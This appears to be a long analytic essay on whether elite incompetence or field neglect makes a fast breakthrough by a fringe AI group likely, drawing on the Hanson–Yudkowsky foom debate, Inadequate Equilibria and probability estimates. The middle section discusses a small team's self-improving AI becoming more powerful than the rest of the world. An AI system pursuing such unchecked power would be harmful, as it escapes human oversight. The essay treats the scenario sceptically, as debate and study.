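# Does the historical competence of elites and fields predict whether fringe AI research can make fast progress?

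## The argument and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly all of them. Some people expect large, fast advances toward these to come from an outside group, meaning a small research group that has no standing in the established field or works on an approach most of the field dismisses. Critics call such research "fringe".

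People base this expectation on two arguments, which they often don't separate. The first is about incompetence: elites make large mistakes and can take years to correct them. Elites here are the people in senior positions in government, business, science and the press whose judgement steers institutions. AI research also has senior people and fashions, so a group that reasons better than they do could find what they have missed and get far ahead quickly.

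The other is an argument from neglect. Before the 2010s AI was a small field, and only a tiny part of it aimed at general intelligence. When few people have worked on a problem, a handful of newcomers may still be able to make large discoveries, no matter how capable the earlier researchers were.

If the field's problem was neglect, every new researcher and every new dollar reduces an outside group's chance of a breakthrough, but if the problem is incompetence, another ten thousand researchers of the same kind change little. Someone who in 2005 expected a breakthrough from outsiders because the field was small should therefore have revisited that view since, while someone who expected it because they thought elites were incompetent might see no reason to.

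Both arguments face the objection that if the discovery were that valuable and that easy, somebody would already have made it. This assumes an efficient field, one in which a capable newcomer should not expect to find valuable discoveries that its members have missed. A field is efficient only if enough able people are looking in roughly the right places and stand to gain from what they find. A related but looser position is that people should defer to experts in general. *Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025), an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), accepts that people can defer too much but argues that this community usually defers too little. It borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's line that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. Ridicule from the mainstream is weak evidence of genius,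 because cranks attract it too.

Much of the argument's history involves one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first planned to build AGI itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to his work.

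### Impressive elites, ordinary AGI researchers

In *Competent Elites*, a blog post of 27 September 2008, Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, took back the low opinion of elites he had held when he was young. He had believed that executives rose by charm and flattery, and that venture capitalists were fools in suits who had somehow got hold of money.

His evidence was a handful of encounters. At a talk by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky queued to point out flaws in Drexler's analogy between defences against hostile nanotechnology and an immune system. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who was ahead of him, did so more thoroughly, starting with the evolutionary trade-off between how virulent a virus is and how well it spreads. At a closed gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, Yudkowsky found that they followed difficult topics faster than most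 people and took up other people's suggestions more readily.

The encounter closest to AI was with Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. Brooks promoted putting AI into robots and replacing deliberation with complicated reflexes, an approach Yudkowsky thought was dreadful. But after hearing Brooks speak in 2007, Yudkowsky placed him at Jurvetson's level or higher. This is a problem for anyone who infers incompetence from disagreement, because a person can lead a field in what looks like the wrong direction and still be formidable.

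These impressions are weak evidence about elites in general, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The executives he had met were the sort who attend futurist conferences or events whose hosts would think of inviting him. The few members of Congress he had met seemed less sharp to him, about on a par with partners at a lesser venture capital firm. One commenter pointed out that chief executives get their jobs partly by seeming brilliant in conversation, which makes conversation a poor test of their ability. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, argued that if Yudkowsky judged intelligence by the same cues that hedge funds and universities use to choose people, his impressions would match those people's status whether or not the cues tracked ability. Yudkowsky accepted the logic but doubted that it explained everything, since he had discussed mathematics with some of them.

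He thought able elites leave the world in such poor shape mainly because even very smart people fall short of the enormously high level of intelligence, experience and rationality at which a serious blunder would be surprising. This explanation supports the part of the argument from incompetence that says institutions fail, but not the part that says outsiders would do better, because an outsider who is no cleverer than the people in charge has no obvious protection against the same kind of blunder.

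The next day's post, Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), ranked the people then trying to build AGI by his impressions of them. Attendees at AGI conferences seemed to him a level above those at an ordinary mainstream AI conference he had once visited, but clearly below famous mainstream researchers such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, then at Google. At an early AGI conference, he had lunch with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation, with plenty of computing power, and learned that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody has to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

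It seems odd that AGI, the field's most ambitious problem, should fail to attract its best people, and Yudkowsky explained this by a selection effect. In the earliest days nobody knew how hard the problem was, so researchers as able as McCarthy took it on and eventually found, with regret, that it could not be done. Later researchers of that calibre saw the difficulty in advance and made their names in mainstream AI, which left AGI to people who had not grasped the difficulty. Since the ability to see how hard a problem is overlaps with the ability to solve it, this selection removed the people with the best chance of solving AGI.

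This both supports and weakens the argument from neglect. A strong newcomer in 2008 would have faced little strong competition, as the argument requires. But strong researchers had stayed away because people like them had tried and failed, so their absence was a sign of difficulty as well as opportunity. The selection effect also counts against anyone who announces an AGI project. On Yudkowsky's account, most such people do so because they underestimate the task, and an observer who cannot judge ability at that level has no good way to pick out the exceptions. Yudkowsky thought he could, and named a few. He also admitted that when he was younger, comparing himself with other would-be AGI builders had left him "way too impressed with myself".

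He allowed that a breakthrough might repopulate AGI research with people of Norvig's class, which would make the researchers of 2008 a poor guide to their successors. Most AGI researchers did not impress or worry him individually, but he thought a crowd of them, sharing partial successes and keeping what worked, might well produce an AGI without understanding it, even if none of them was brilliant.

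### Could one small team outrun the world?

Hanson thought that crowds accounted for nearly all progress. In November and December 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on their blog about whether a single AI project could go from insignificance to overwhelming power, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson summarized the scenario in a later essay, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. A small team and its AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds one big innovation in the system's architecture, and the system soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Both men called this "foom". Hanson gave it less than a 1% chance and guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

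Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop, so that a whole set of tools improves together. UberTool has found such a set. It plans to spend millions improving these tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and consider what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He noted that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

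Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could make their users better at improving computers, and who led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project was close to an ideal test of UberTool. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a missing insight was to blame, because he thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped the team much. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

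Yudkowsky's first reaction, by his own account, was bafflement that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI. His considered answer turns on one quantity. Let *k* be the size of the further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can process its own source and come out faster. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, so that *k* = 0.2. The gains add up to

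20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%,

and there they stop. With *k* above 1, each round exceeds the last and the process runs away, like a chain reaction in uranium. Self-modification alone is not enough to get there. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules, and it still ran out of steam.

Yudkowsky applied this to the laboratory in his 26 November post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He argued that most of the work of invention happens in the inventor's head, where a computer mouse doesn't help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into using the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. A small laboratory also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own output by 50% speeds up that progress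 by only 0.5%.

In this reply, Yudkowsky conceded most of Hanson's point about human teams. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to advance faster than the rest of the world, because progress in computing depended on thousands or millions of engineers whom no laboratory could replace. He made an exception only for a project whose product does the research itself, which excludes clever people who merely have good tools and a low opinion of institutions. The small team must also build the self-improving AI before the exception can apply, so it still matters how much is left to discover.

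Hanson framed that question as architecture against content. Architecture is a system's basic structure, and content is the mass of particular knowledge and routines inside it. If minds are mostly content, the large community that accumulates content wins. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. He then imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power and so helping the team find the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million (2^20), which he still thought was nowhere near enough. He thought AI researchers kept reusing a few architectures and that their systems had far too little content.

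Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and in a live debate with Hanson in 2011 he estimated that roughly ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality were missing. He pictured an AI team much like the "wannabe" teams of the day, which would add its own insights to the published ones and build "a brain in a box in a basement". One argument for so low a number was that the human genome has some thirty thousand genes for the whole body, which leaves limited room for a complicated brain design. He arrived at the number by reading surveys of cognitive science and judging how much they left unexplained, which he conceded was hard to quantify. This is weak support for the number that most affects a small team's chances. Hanson compared such a team to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a few companions on an island. He still thought that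 somebody should work on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky was a good candidate.

They also disagreed about whether a leader's gains would spread. Hanson had listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when information leaks and competitors share standards. Knowledge of farming and industry had leaked widely, and Edinburgh gained something from its early part in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another condition, the degree to which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He observed that AI projects hardly traded with each other at all. They wrote their own code and let each program learn from scratch, so an improvement in one would not spread to the others. He was describing AI in 2008, and he granted that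 the conclusion could change if projects changed how they worked.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson put the usual objection to Yudkowsky personally. He asked why, if Yudkowsky had clues that the rest of the field lacked, he could not say what they were. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his positions, mostly without the reasons for them, and the two never agreed. Hanson had expected machine intelligence to come first from emulations of human brains. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Hanson's side of the debate had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced so much faster than brain emulation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress and argued it against Yudkowsky in 2021.

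## Splitting the claim into steps that can be checked

For a particular outside group to make a large, fast advance in AI, four claims must be true: the established field has missed a large discovery, a small group could make it, this group will make it first, and the result will grow fast before others copy it. Arguments that elites are incompetent, or that few people have worked on the problem, mostly support the first claim.

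The probability of the whole is a product, in which each factor assumes that the steps before it have come true:

P(discovery unmade) × P(a small group could make it, given that) × P(this group is first, given both) × P(fast growth before others copy it, given all three)

Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Suppose there is an even chance that the field has left such a discovery unmade, and a 0.2 chance that a small group could then make it. Suppose this group's chance of being first is 0.02, and the chance of fast growth after that is 0.3. Then

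0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006,

or six chances in ten thousand.

Suppose someone reads a damning history of scientific institutions and raises the probability that the field has missed something from 0.5 to 0.9. The result is 0.00108, less than double the original estimate. Raising that probability to 1 would bring the result to only 0.0012.

The result depends far more on whether the claim is about this group or about outsiders in general. Suppose there are twenty-five equally promising outside groups, each with a 0.02 chance of being first. Only one can be first, so the chances add up, and the chance that some outside group gets there first is 0.5. Replacing 0.02 with 0.5 raises the product to 0.015, twenty-five times as large. Someone can therefore take outsiders seriously as a class and still give any one of them very poor odds. People often cite a famous case of a vindicated outsider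 in favour of one group, though it is evidence about the class.

A low opinion of the field can also raise the later factors, because weak rivals are less likely to get there first and slow ones take longer to copy. A critic who lets it change only the first factor is being unfair. Suppose the established field has no chance of being first and the twenty-five outside groups share the whole probability equally. Each group's chance then rises to 0.04. Suppose also that slow copying doubles the chance of fast growth to 0.6. With the 0.9 from before, the product is 0.00432, about seven times the starting figure. But a low opinion of the field cannot raise this group's chance of being first above 0.04, because it helps the other twenty-four groups just as much. A higher chance would need evidence about the group itself.

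| Assumption | Discovery unmade | Small group could make it | Gets there first | Fast growth | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |
| Field has probably missed something | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.00108 |
| Field is also weak and slow to copy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.00432 |
| Any outside group will do | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

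It also matters why nobody has made the discovery yet. Giving a small group a 0.2 chance of success may be too low if hardly anyone has looked, and is probably too high if able people gave up, as Yudkowsky thought they had with AGI.

Splitting a claim into steps can also unfairly favour the sceptic. Almost any claim looks improbable when split into enough steps, especially if someone forgets that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps hold, or leaves out other routes to the same result. The chain is more useful for seeing which steps a person has argued for than for calculating an overall probability.

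### Why a field might leave something undone

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when a person should expect to do better than established institutions. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, starts with an old joke about two economists who see a $20 bill on the street. One says it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up. On a quiet street he would often be wrong. Yudkowsky asked twenty young people, and five had found a $20 bill. But a bill that has been lying in Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down.

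Large companies' share prices are like the station floor. Firms pay physics PhDs very well to look for errors in them, and these people soon learn whether they were right. Whoever finds an error makes money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. The book calls a price efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict its average change. The price may still move sharply tomorrow, but you can't predict the direction better than the market.

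Many things are less efficient than that, but an outsider still can't benefit from the inefficiency. Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup, raised $41 million while people on a programmers' forum predicted it would fail. It did, and Apple took on the team for $7 million. The forecasters made no money because nobody could bet against the shares of a private startup. In the book's terms, the price was inefficient but not exploitable, because a flaw is exploitable only if a particular person can use it to do better.

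The book's remaining term, "adequate", describes a system that takes the available chances to do good at a reasonable cost. Yudkowsky illustrates inadequacy with a toy model of academic research. Researchers take on any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and funders pay for anything that brings them enough prestige. Everyone works hard and competes fiercely for these rewards, but a project that would save many lives and brings neither citations nor prestige stays undone. An altruistic researcher who wants to do it can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

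The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), describes the book's three explanations for such failures. Sometimes the people who decide gain nothing by deciding well. Sometimes the people who know the answer aren't listened to, because false experts sound just as confident. And sometimes several parts of a system would have to change at once. For example, people stay on a social network they dislike as long as their friends are there.

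Someone who sees the failure may still be unable to take advantage of it. In what Yudkowsky calls the Free Energy Fallacy, a newcomer notices that a system meant for cooking omelettes produces terrible ones, and expects to take over by cooking better ones. But the people in the system are competing for publications, grants and prestige, which they don't get by cooking good omelettes. An outside AI group that shows how badly the field is run is in the newcomer's position. It still has to explain how it will manage without the money, staff and attention that everyone else is competing for.

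Yudkowsky's explanation for MIRI was that it was funded by individual donations, so its researchers could take on long, risky projects without having to publish constantly. This is plausible, since academics themselves complain about the pressure to publish. It is a good reason to expect MIRI to do different work, but a weaker reason to expect faster progress on anything the rest of the field also wants.

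The book's own AI example is alignment, which the field did not much want to work on. The opening chapter recalls that before 2015 plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. Few researchers stood to gain from alignment work, so its neglect was poor evidence that there was nothing to find. But companies and academics are both rewarded for making AI more capable, so a large discovery there is much more likely to have been made already.

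Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, draws a similar lesson from the book in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). He says contrarians usually fail when they compete with many others for something everybody wants, such as money or fame, but have better chances where bad incentives stop even the experts who agree with them from acting. Aaronson thinks his own field is healthier than most because it has plenty of well-defined problems, needs no expensive equipment and gives credit to any outsider who solves one of those problems. Yet he asks why it took outsiders to invent Bitcoin and develop quantum computing. Low barriers evidently don't guarantee that a field's members will find everything, although they make it easier for an outsider to get a hearing.

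### The Bank of Japan and the light bulbs

The book relies heavily on two examples to argue that an amateur can sometimes know better, and Yudkowsky calls both of them cherry-picked. In a footnote to a report on AI, he had declined to use Japan as a model of growth in a developed economy because he thought its monetary policy was deranged and its central bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know this. The friend had reason to ask, because he had seen Yudkowsky endorse a theory of obesity that turned out badly wrong, and had more recently won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

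Yudkowsky's answer was about incentives. Only the Bank of Japan could change Japan's money supply, and its governors got no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the error could not fix it, and they could not profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it. Alexander illustrates the governors' incentives with made-up scores. If the economy booms, a governor scores 10 whether he kept money tight or printed more. If it collapses, a governor who kept money tight scores 0 and one who printed more scores −10, because central bankers regard tight money as the responsible choice. Tight money is therefore never worse for the governor, even when it is worse for the country.

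Less than a month after the friend's question, the bank changed its policy under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. The book reports that real GDP, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%, and that the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that this part of the story is wrong and that the error undermines a key point of the book. He said the new policy's benefits were much less dramatic than Yudkowsky had claimed, but did not call the policy a mistake. Japan's real GDP grew by about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017. Economists also generally expect extra money to raise real output only temporarily, so "trillions of dollars" is a very large claim.

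The book's defenders can reply that Japan never really tried the critics' remedy. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023), an economics article, describes the bank as trying and failing, from 2013 to 2022, to reach 2% inflation by influencing what people expected. If the critics' remedy was sustained inflation, Japan did not get it, and their prediction is untested rather than refuted. This reply defends the economics better than it defends the example, which was meant to show that events had confirmed an amateur's judgement. The point about the governors' incentives still holds, since it never depended on what happened to GDP, but it shows only that the bank could have been wrong for years.

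Another problem is selection, which the opening chapter itself raises. Governments that take up a critic's idea will tend to pick the most respectable one. A commenter on the chapter imagines a critic with fifty proposals. The government tries ten and eight work, which looks excellent, but any expert could have seen that thirty of the other forty were foolish. How well the adopted ideas worked is therefore little evidence about the ideas that were not adopted, and an outside group's boldest idea about AI is likely to be one that a government would not have adopted.

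The other example is Yudkowsky's attempt to treat his wife's severe winter depression. The usual treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, had failed, but a stay in Chile, with real sunlight, had worked. He reasoned that more light might work too, found no published study of it, and put up 130 LED bulbs for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

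This is one patient with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. At least one other person had already tried it and written about it online. A commenter on the chapter thought that somebody has already tried most such remedies, but that family doctors don't hear about cheap ones that nobody can patent. If so, the failure was more in spreading the idea than in having it. Still, the experiment was cheap, and it was reasonable to run it without first settling how competent medicine is.

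Neither example involves beating a competitive field at its own work. In Japan's case, Yudkowsky chose between groups of economists who already disagreed, and his side included Nobel laureates. He says this is far easier than making an original contribution to any reasonably healthy field, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it yourself. A group that hopes to make a large discovery in AI is attempting the harder task, so accepting everything the book says about the Bank of Japan gives someone very little reason to back that group.

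### How to avoid seeing failure everywhere

Yudkowsky warns that his method is easy to abuse, because anyone slightly less sceptical of their own reasoning can argue that almost any system is inadequate, whether or not it is. His remedy is to check what else the explanation predicts. In one of the book's main cases, American hospitals went on for years giving sick infants a feeding formula although doctors knew of a safer one. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy the safer formula in another state, which is evidence against the cynical explanation that parents don't really care about their babies.

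The same check applies to AI. If someone says that researchers ignore a promising approach because it is unfashionable or because they lack the courage to pursue it, it should be possible to find people whose careers suffered because they tried it, or who got good results that others disregarded. If the only evidence that the field ignores promising approaches is that it rejects the group's idea, no one has tested the explanation.

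Alexander liked the book but thought it treated the outside view unfairly. Taking the outside view means judging your own case by how similar cases usually turn out, even when your own reasons feel convincing. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations certain that he should buy a time-share in a holiday flat. Each time, the family reminded him that the buyers all regretted it, and he didn't buy. Yudkowsky had written that he would take this sort of modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. Alexander answered that modesty is meant to stop people from making mistakes that hurt them, so great accomplishments are the wrong place to look for its benefits.

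Part of Yudkowsky's defence is that his readers are more rational than average and should not simply defer to the average opinion. Alexander thought this was probably true, but it bothered him that people who are wrong about their own rationality would accept the argument just as readily. He compared it to a financial advice book that tells its reader to buy lots of stocks, sent in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. Somebody judging an outside AI group has to find out whether its members really are more rational than average, and can't settle that from the group's confidence.

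Aaronson had a different complaint. He doubted that most failures need the book's explanation of how intelligent, well-meaning people can produce terrible results together. In about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he reached one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If he is right, plain incompetence is more common than the book suggests. That would support the argument from incompetence, but it would also make failures harder to predict, since you can't find the unhelpful person by analyzing incentives.

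### If a few people can do it, why not many?

The steps in the chain are also in tension, because the easier a discovery is for a small group, the easier it should be for a larger one. This objection came up in a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, which Peter Hurford started by asking what MIRI's estimate was based on. Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone else was doing MIRI's kind of work. He wrote that it is hard to add much to a rope that many people are pulling, "But this is not a well-tugged rope!" Success mainly meant building a Friendly AI, his term for a powerful AI that is reliably good for humanity, though he would also count it as success if others used MIRI's work.

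One commenter thought that humanity was probably doomed, but that if it survived, MIRI had perhaps a 50% chance of having made a valuable contribution. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, rejected this combination in a long reply. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build AGI in under fifty years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman but ran 1,200 times as fast should be able to do it in less than a month. His estimate is conservative, because fifty years is 600 months, and at 1,200 times the speed even a team of the original size would need only half a month.

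Shulman made the same point about people. If a small group could solve the problem in a few decades, he argued, a large part of the AI community could probably solve it in a fraction of the time once it tried, and it would be more likely to try as AGI came visibly closer. He wrote that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig already knew of the risk but thought it was too early to act.

Suppose someone decides that the discovery is easier than it looked and raises a small group's chance of being able to make it from 0.2 to 0.8. The discovery is then easier for larger rivals too. If that lowers the small group's chance of being first from 0.02 to 0.005, the chain's product is still 0.0006. For the product to rise, the group needs a reason why its rivals will not try, or why their size will not help them.

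Yudkowsky's rope argument was a reason of the former kind. It was fair in 2013, but it holds only while the others stay away. He added that the work was probably highly serial, with each step depending on the one before, so starting early would help more than adding many people later. This answers the point about mobilizing more people better than the point about fast AIs, which would also get through serial steps faster.

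Wei Dai, another participant, thought size might not help because making a superintelligence safe was mostly a philosophical problem. He worried that people would overestimate how far such work can be divided up or sped up with money. AIs might also become very good at technical problems while remaining poor at philosophical ones. Shulman suggested giving them small tasks whose results people could check, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma, and having them check each other. Dai found this risky because solving a fifty-year problem in a month would leave people hardly any time to supervise. He accepted, however, that the argument counted against the view that either Yudkowsky's plan succeeds or the world dies.

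Dai's reply gives little support to a group that expects to make AI more capable. Progress on capabilities is largely technical and often measurable, and more people and money do speed up that kind of work. Dai himself expected the AIs Shulman described to be better at improving AI than at making it safe.

Shulman also objected that Yudkowsky's arguments tended to show that someone could complete one step, rather than that MIRI would complete every step its plan required. He thought that work on AI risk as a whole had a small-to-medium chance of making an enormous difference. MIRI's share had to be far smaller, because AGI might be too far off for MIRI's work to matter, MIRI's approach might turn out to be irrelevant, or others might have done the same work anyway. He estimated that MIRI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than ten percentage points, but still thought it worth funding.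 He noted that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and that this is no reason to close them.

Yudkowsky answered that people sometimes do the impossible, and that he had no idea how to estimate the chance in advance. He mentioned his plan to write the world's most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and use it to recruit mathematical olympiad medallists, which he thought the same sceptics would have dismissed. He considered debating the odds a waste of effort, because people find unforeseen opportunities by working on the hardest part of a problem. This may well be good advice for a researcher, but it is less useful to a donor choosing between MIRI and something else. Shulman replied that overconfidence is common among founders who fail as well as those who succeed, and that Yudkowsky had made the same appeal before projects that failed. He was willing to revise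 his view in light of successes, but a popular novel was roughly what he would have expected from someone with Yudkowsky's gift for writing, and it was little evidence about basic research in AI.

Yudkowsky then asked Shulman what result would change his mind. Shulman answered that two AI advances as big as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks would, if a small MIRI team made them and people like Norvig agreed they were that big. Such a result would strongly support the idea that MIRI could be more productive than the rest of the field. But Yudkowsky had estimated two years earlier that about ten such insights were missing, and Shulman noted that two would be only part of what it would take to build a safe AGI before anyone else built one.

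## What the record of elites says about a research field

People who argue from elite incompetence usually take their examples from public affairs. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, did so in 2013 when he asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". He worried partly because he thought elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change unwisely.

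Muehlhauser also set out, without endorsing it, a hopeful argument whose basic structure came from Carl Shulman. The argument was that elites will probably take precautions if they can see powerful AI coming, as they did with asteroids. They probably will see it coming, because performance in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly, and new ideas often need years of tweaking. Leaders who lack expertise can still find the best experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. Muehlhauser was not much comforted, because he thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%.

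The step about visible signals matters most for an outside group. If AI improves smoothly, for reasons that researchers at the time understand, no small team makes a sudden leap. Someone who expects a leap has to reject that step, but can still believe that elites are competent, because a sudden breakthrough by a small team would catch even a very capable government unprepared.

Muehlhauser's answer to his question was "probably not". In *Elites and AI* (2013) he collected other people's opinions, which he warned were not representative of any group. The economist James Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries racing to build superhuman AI. Both know that haste could destroy the world, but they hurry for fear of losing. The philosopher Ken Taylor expected people to handle AI badly, as they do everything, and compared it to nuclear technology, which arrived during a war. Among the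 optimists, Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that only two nuclear weapons had been used although more than 10,000 existed. Paul Christiano expected people to meet the problems of controlling AI in order of difficulty, so that each would be only slightly harder than the last.

Hardly any of this is about missed discoveries. The pessimists mostly assume that researchers will succeed in building very powerful AI, and worry about what happens next. Taylor's example counts against inferring bad research from bad politics, because physicists went from discovering fission in December 1938 to a working bomb in July 1945, mostly during a world war.

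### Less reliable than whom?

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose these people by signs that many others accept, such as academic or business success, rather than by who impresses him personally. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent, a much larger group than the holders of senior positions. He expects these people would defer to physicists on physics and to doctors on medicine.

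Beckstead grants that elites are often wrong, but he cares whether they are less reliable than you. Suppose the 2008 crisis taught you that people are much worse than you had thought at pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. This justifies trusting your own prices over theirs only if you have reason to think you are less prone to the same mistake. Someone who backs an outside AI group because elites were wrong about the Iraq War has skipped this comparison.

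Beckstead also warned against mixing two standards of evidence. Suppose trustworthy people would put the odds on an outsider's idea at 1 to 100. The outsider then gets a result that the outsider considers 100 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the two gives even odds, but the second number is only the outsider's judgement. If trustworthy people would have called the result 5 times as likely, the odds are 1 to 20, a chance of just under 5%.

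He suggests testing an unusual view by trying to convince a broad range of impressive people. Convincing them is different from beating them in an argument. For example, the world's smartest creationist could easily out-argue an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution, but that should hardly change the student's mind.

Beckstead thinks his rule is weakest where you could gain a lot by ignoring common opinion while giving up little, and where you would find out fairly soon whether you were right. He mentions startup ideas and scientific hypotheses, and would bet on a few of these without convincing anybody first. Some AI research fits this exception, since a small team can test an idea on a modest budget within months. That is a reason to try the idea, or pay someone to try it, but not to expect it to work. The most successful people are often unconventional, but as in gambling,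 the riskiest strategies may produce both the biggest winners and the biggest losers. A plan that needs ten years of secret work before anyone can check it doesn't fit Beckstead's exception.

### Ministries and laboratories

A government that invades a country gets one try. The results take years to appear, and people still dispute what would have happened otherwise. An AI researcher who changes a training method can often compare it with the old one on the same test within days, and rivals can repeat the comparison. Competence seems to depend on this kind of feedback within government too. A commenter on Muehlhauser's collection mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver had praised government weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right. Bankers before 2008 were well paid and competitive, but many collected bonuses on mortgage investments years before the losses showed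 up.

Politicians and researchers also have different incentives. The same commenter quoted Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who found the politicians he had met thoughtful and well-meaning but thought that about 90% of their effort went into thwarting the other party. Researchers have rivals too, but a good way to beat them is to get better results. Laboratories also hire people largely for their past research, whereas voters and party members choose politicians for many reasons besides skill at handling the next crisis.

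These differences protect a field from some errors more than others. Researchers can learn from a quick test whether a method works now, but they learn much less about which approach would succeed after ten years of development. A laboratory head choosing between approaches is in something like a minister's position, with few tries and a long wait for results. The case for extending distrust of elites to AI research is strongest for these choices.

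Even so, a public failure should move an estimate about AI research only slightly. Suppose there is an even chance that the field has left a large discovery unmade. Suppose also that a disaster like the Iraq War had a 0.9 chance of happening in a world where researchers miss such discoveries, and a 0.8 chance in a world where they don't. After the disaster, the probability that the field has missed something is

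(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

A disaster caused by elites should greatly change our estimate of a research field's health only if such disasters are much less likely when research is healthy, and there is little sign that they are. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and in April the Human Genome Project, which the US government had largely funded, announced that it had finished two years early.

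### Covid-19 tests and vaccines

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a closer comparison, because countries faced the same virus in the same months. Scientists in China published its genome on 11 January 2020. On 4 February the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Within days, state laboratories found that the kits were unreliable, but most other laboratories could not use their own tests until the FDA relaxed its rules on 29 February. South Korea confirmed its first case at about the same time as the United States. It approved a private company's test on 4 February and by early March was testing more than 10,000 people a day.

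Official advice was no better. On 29 February the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks and said masks did not effectively protect the general public. On 3 April the CDC recommended that the public wear cloth masks.

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine by 13 January, two days after the genome appeared. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked. Its efficacy was 95% in a trial of about 43,000 people, and Britain authorized it on 2 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

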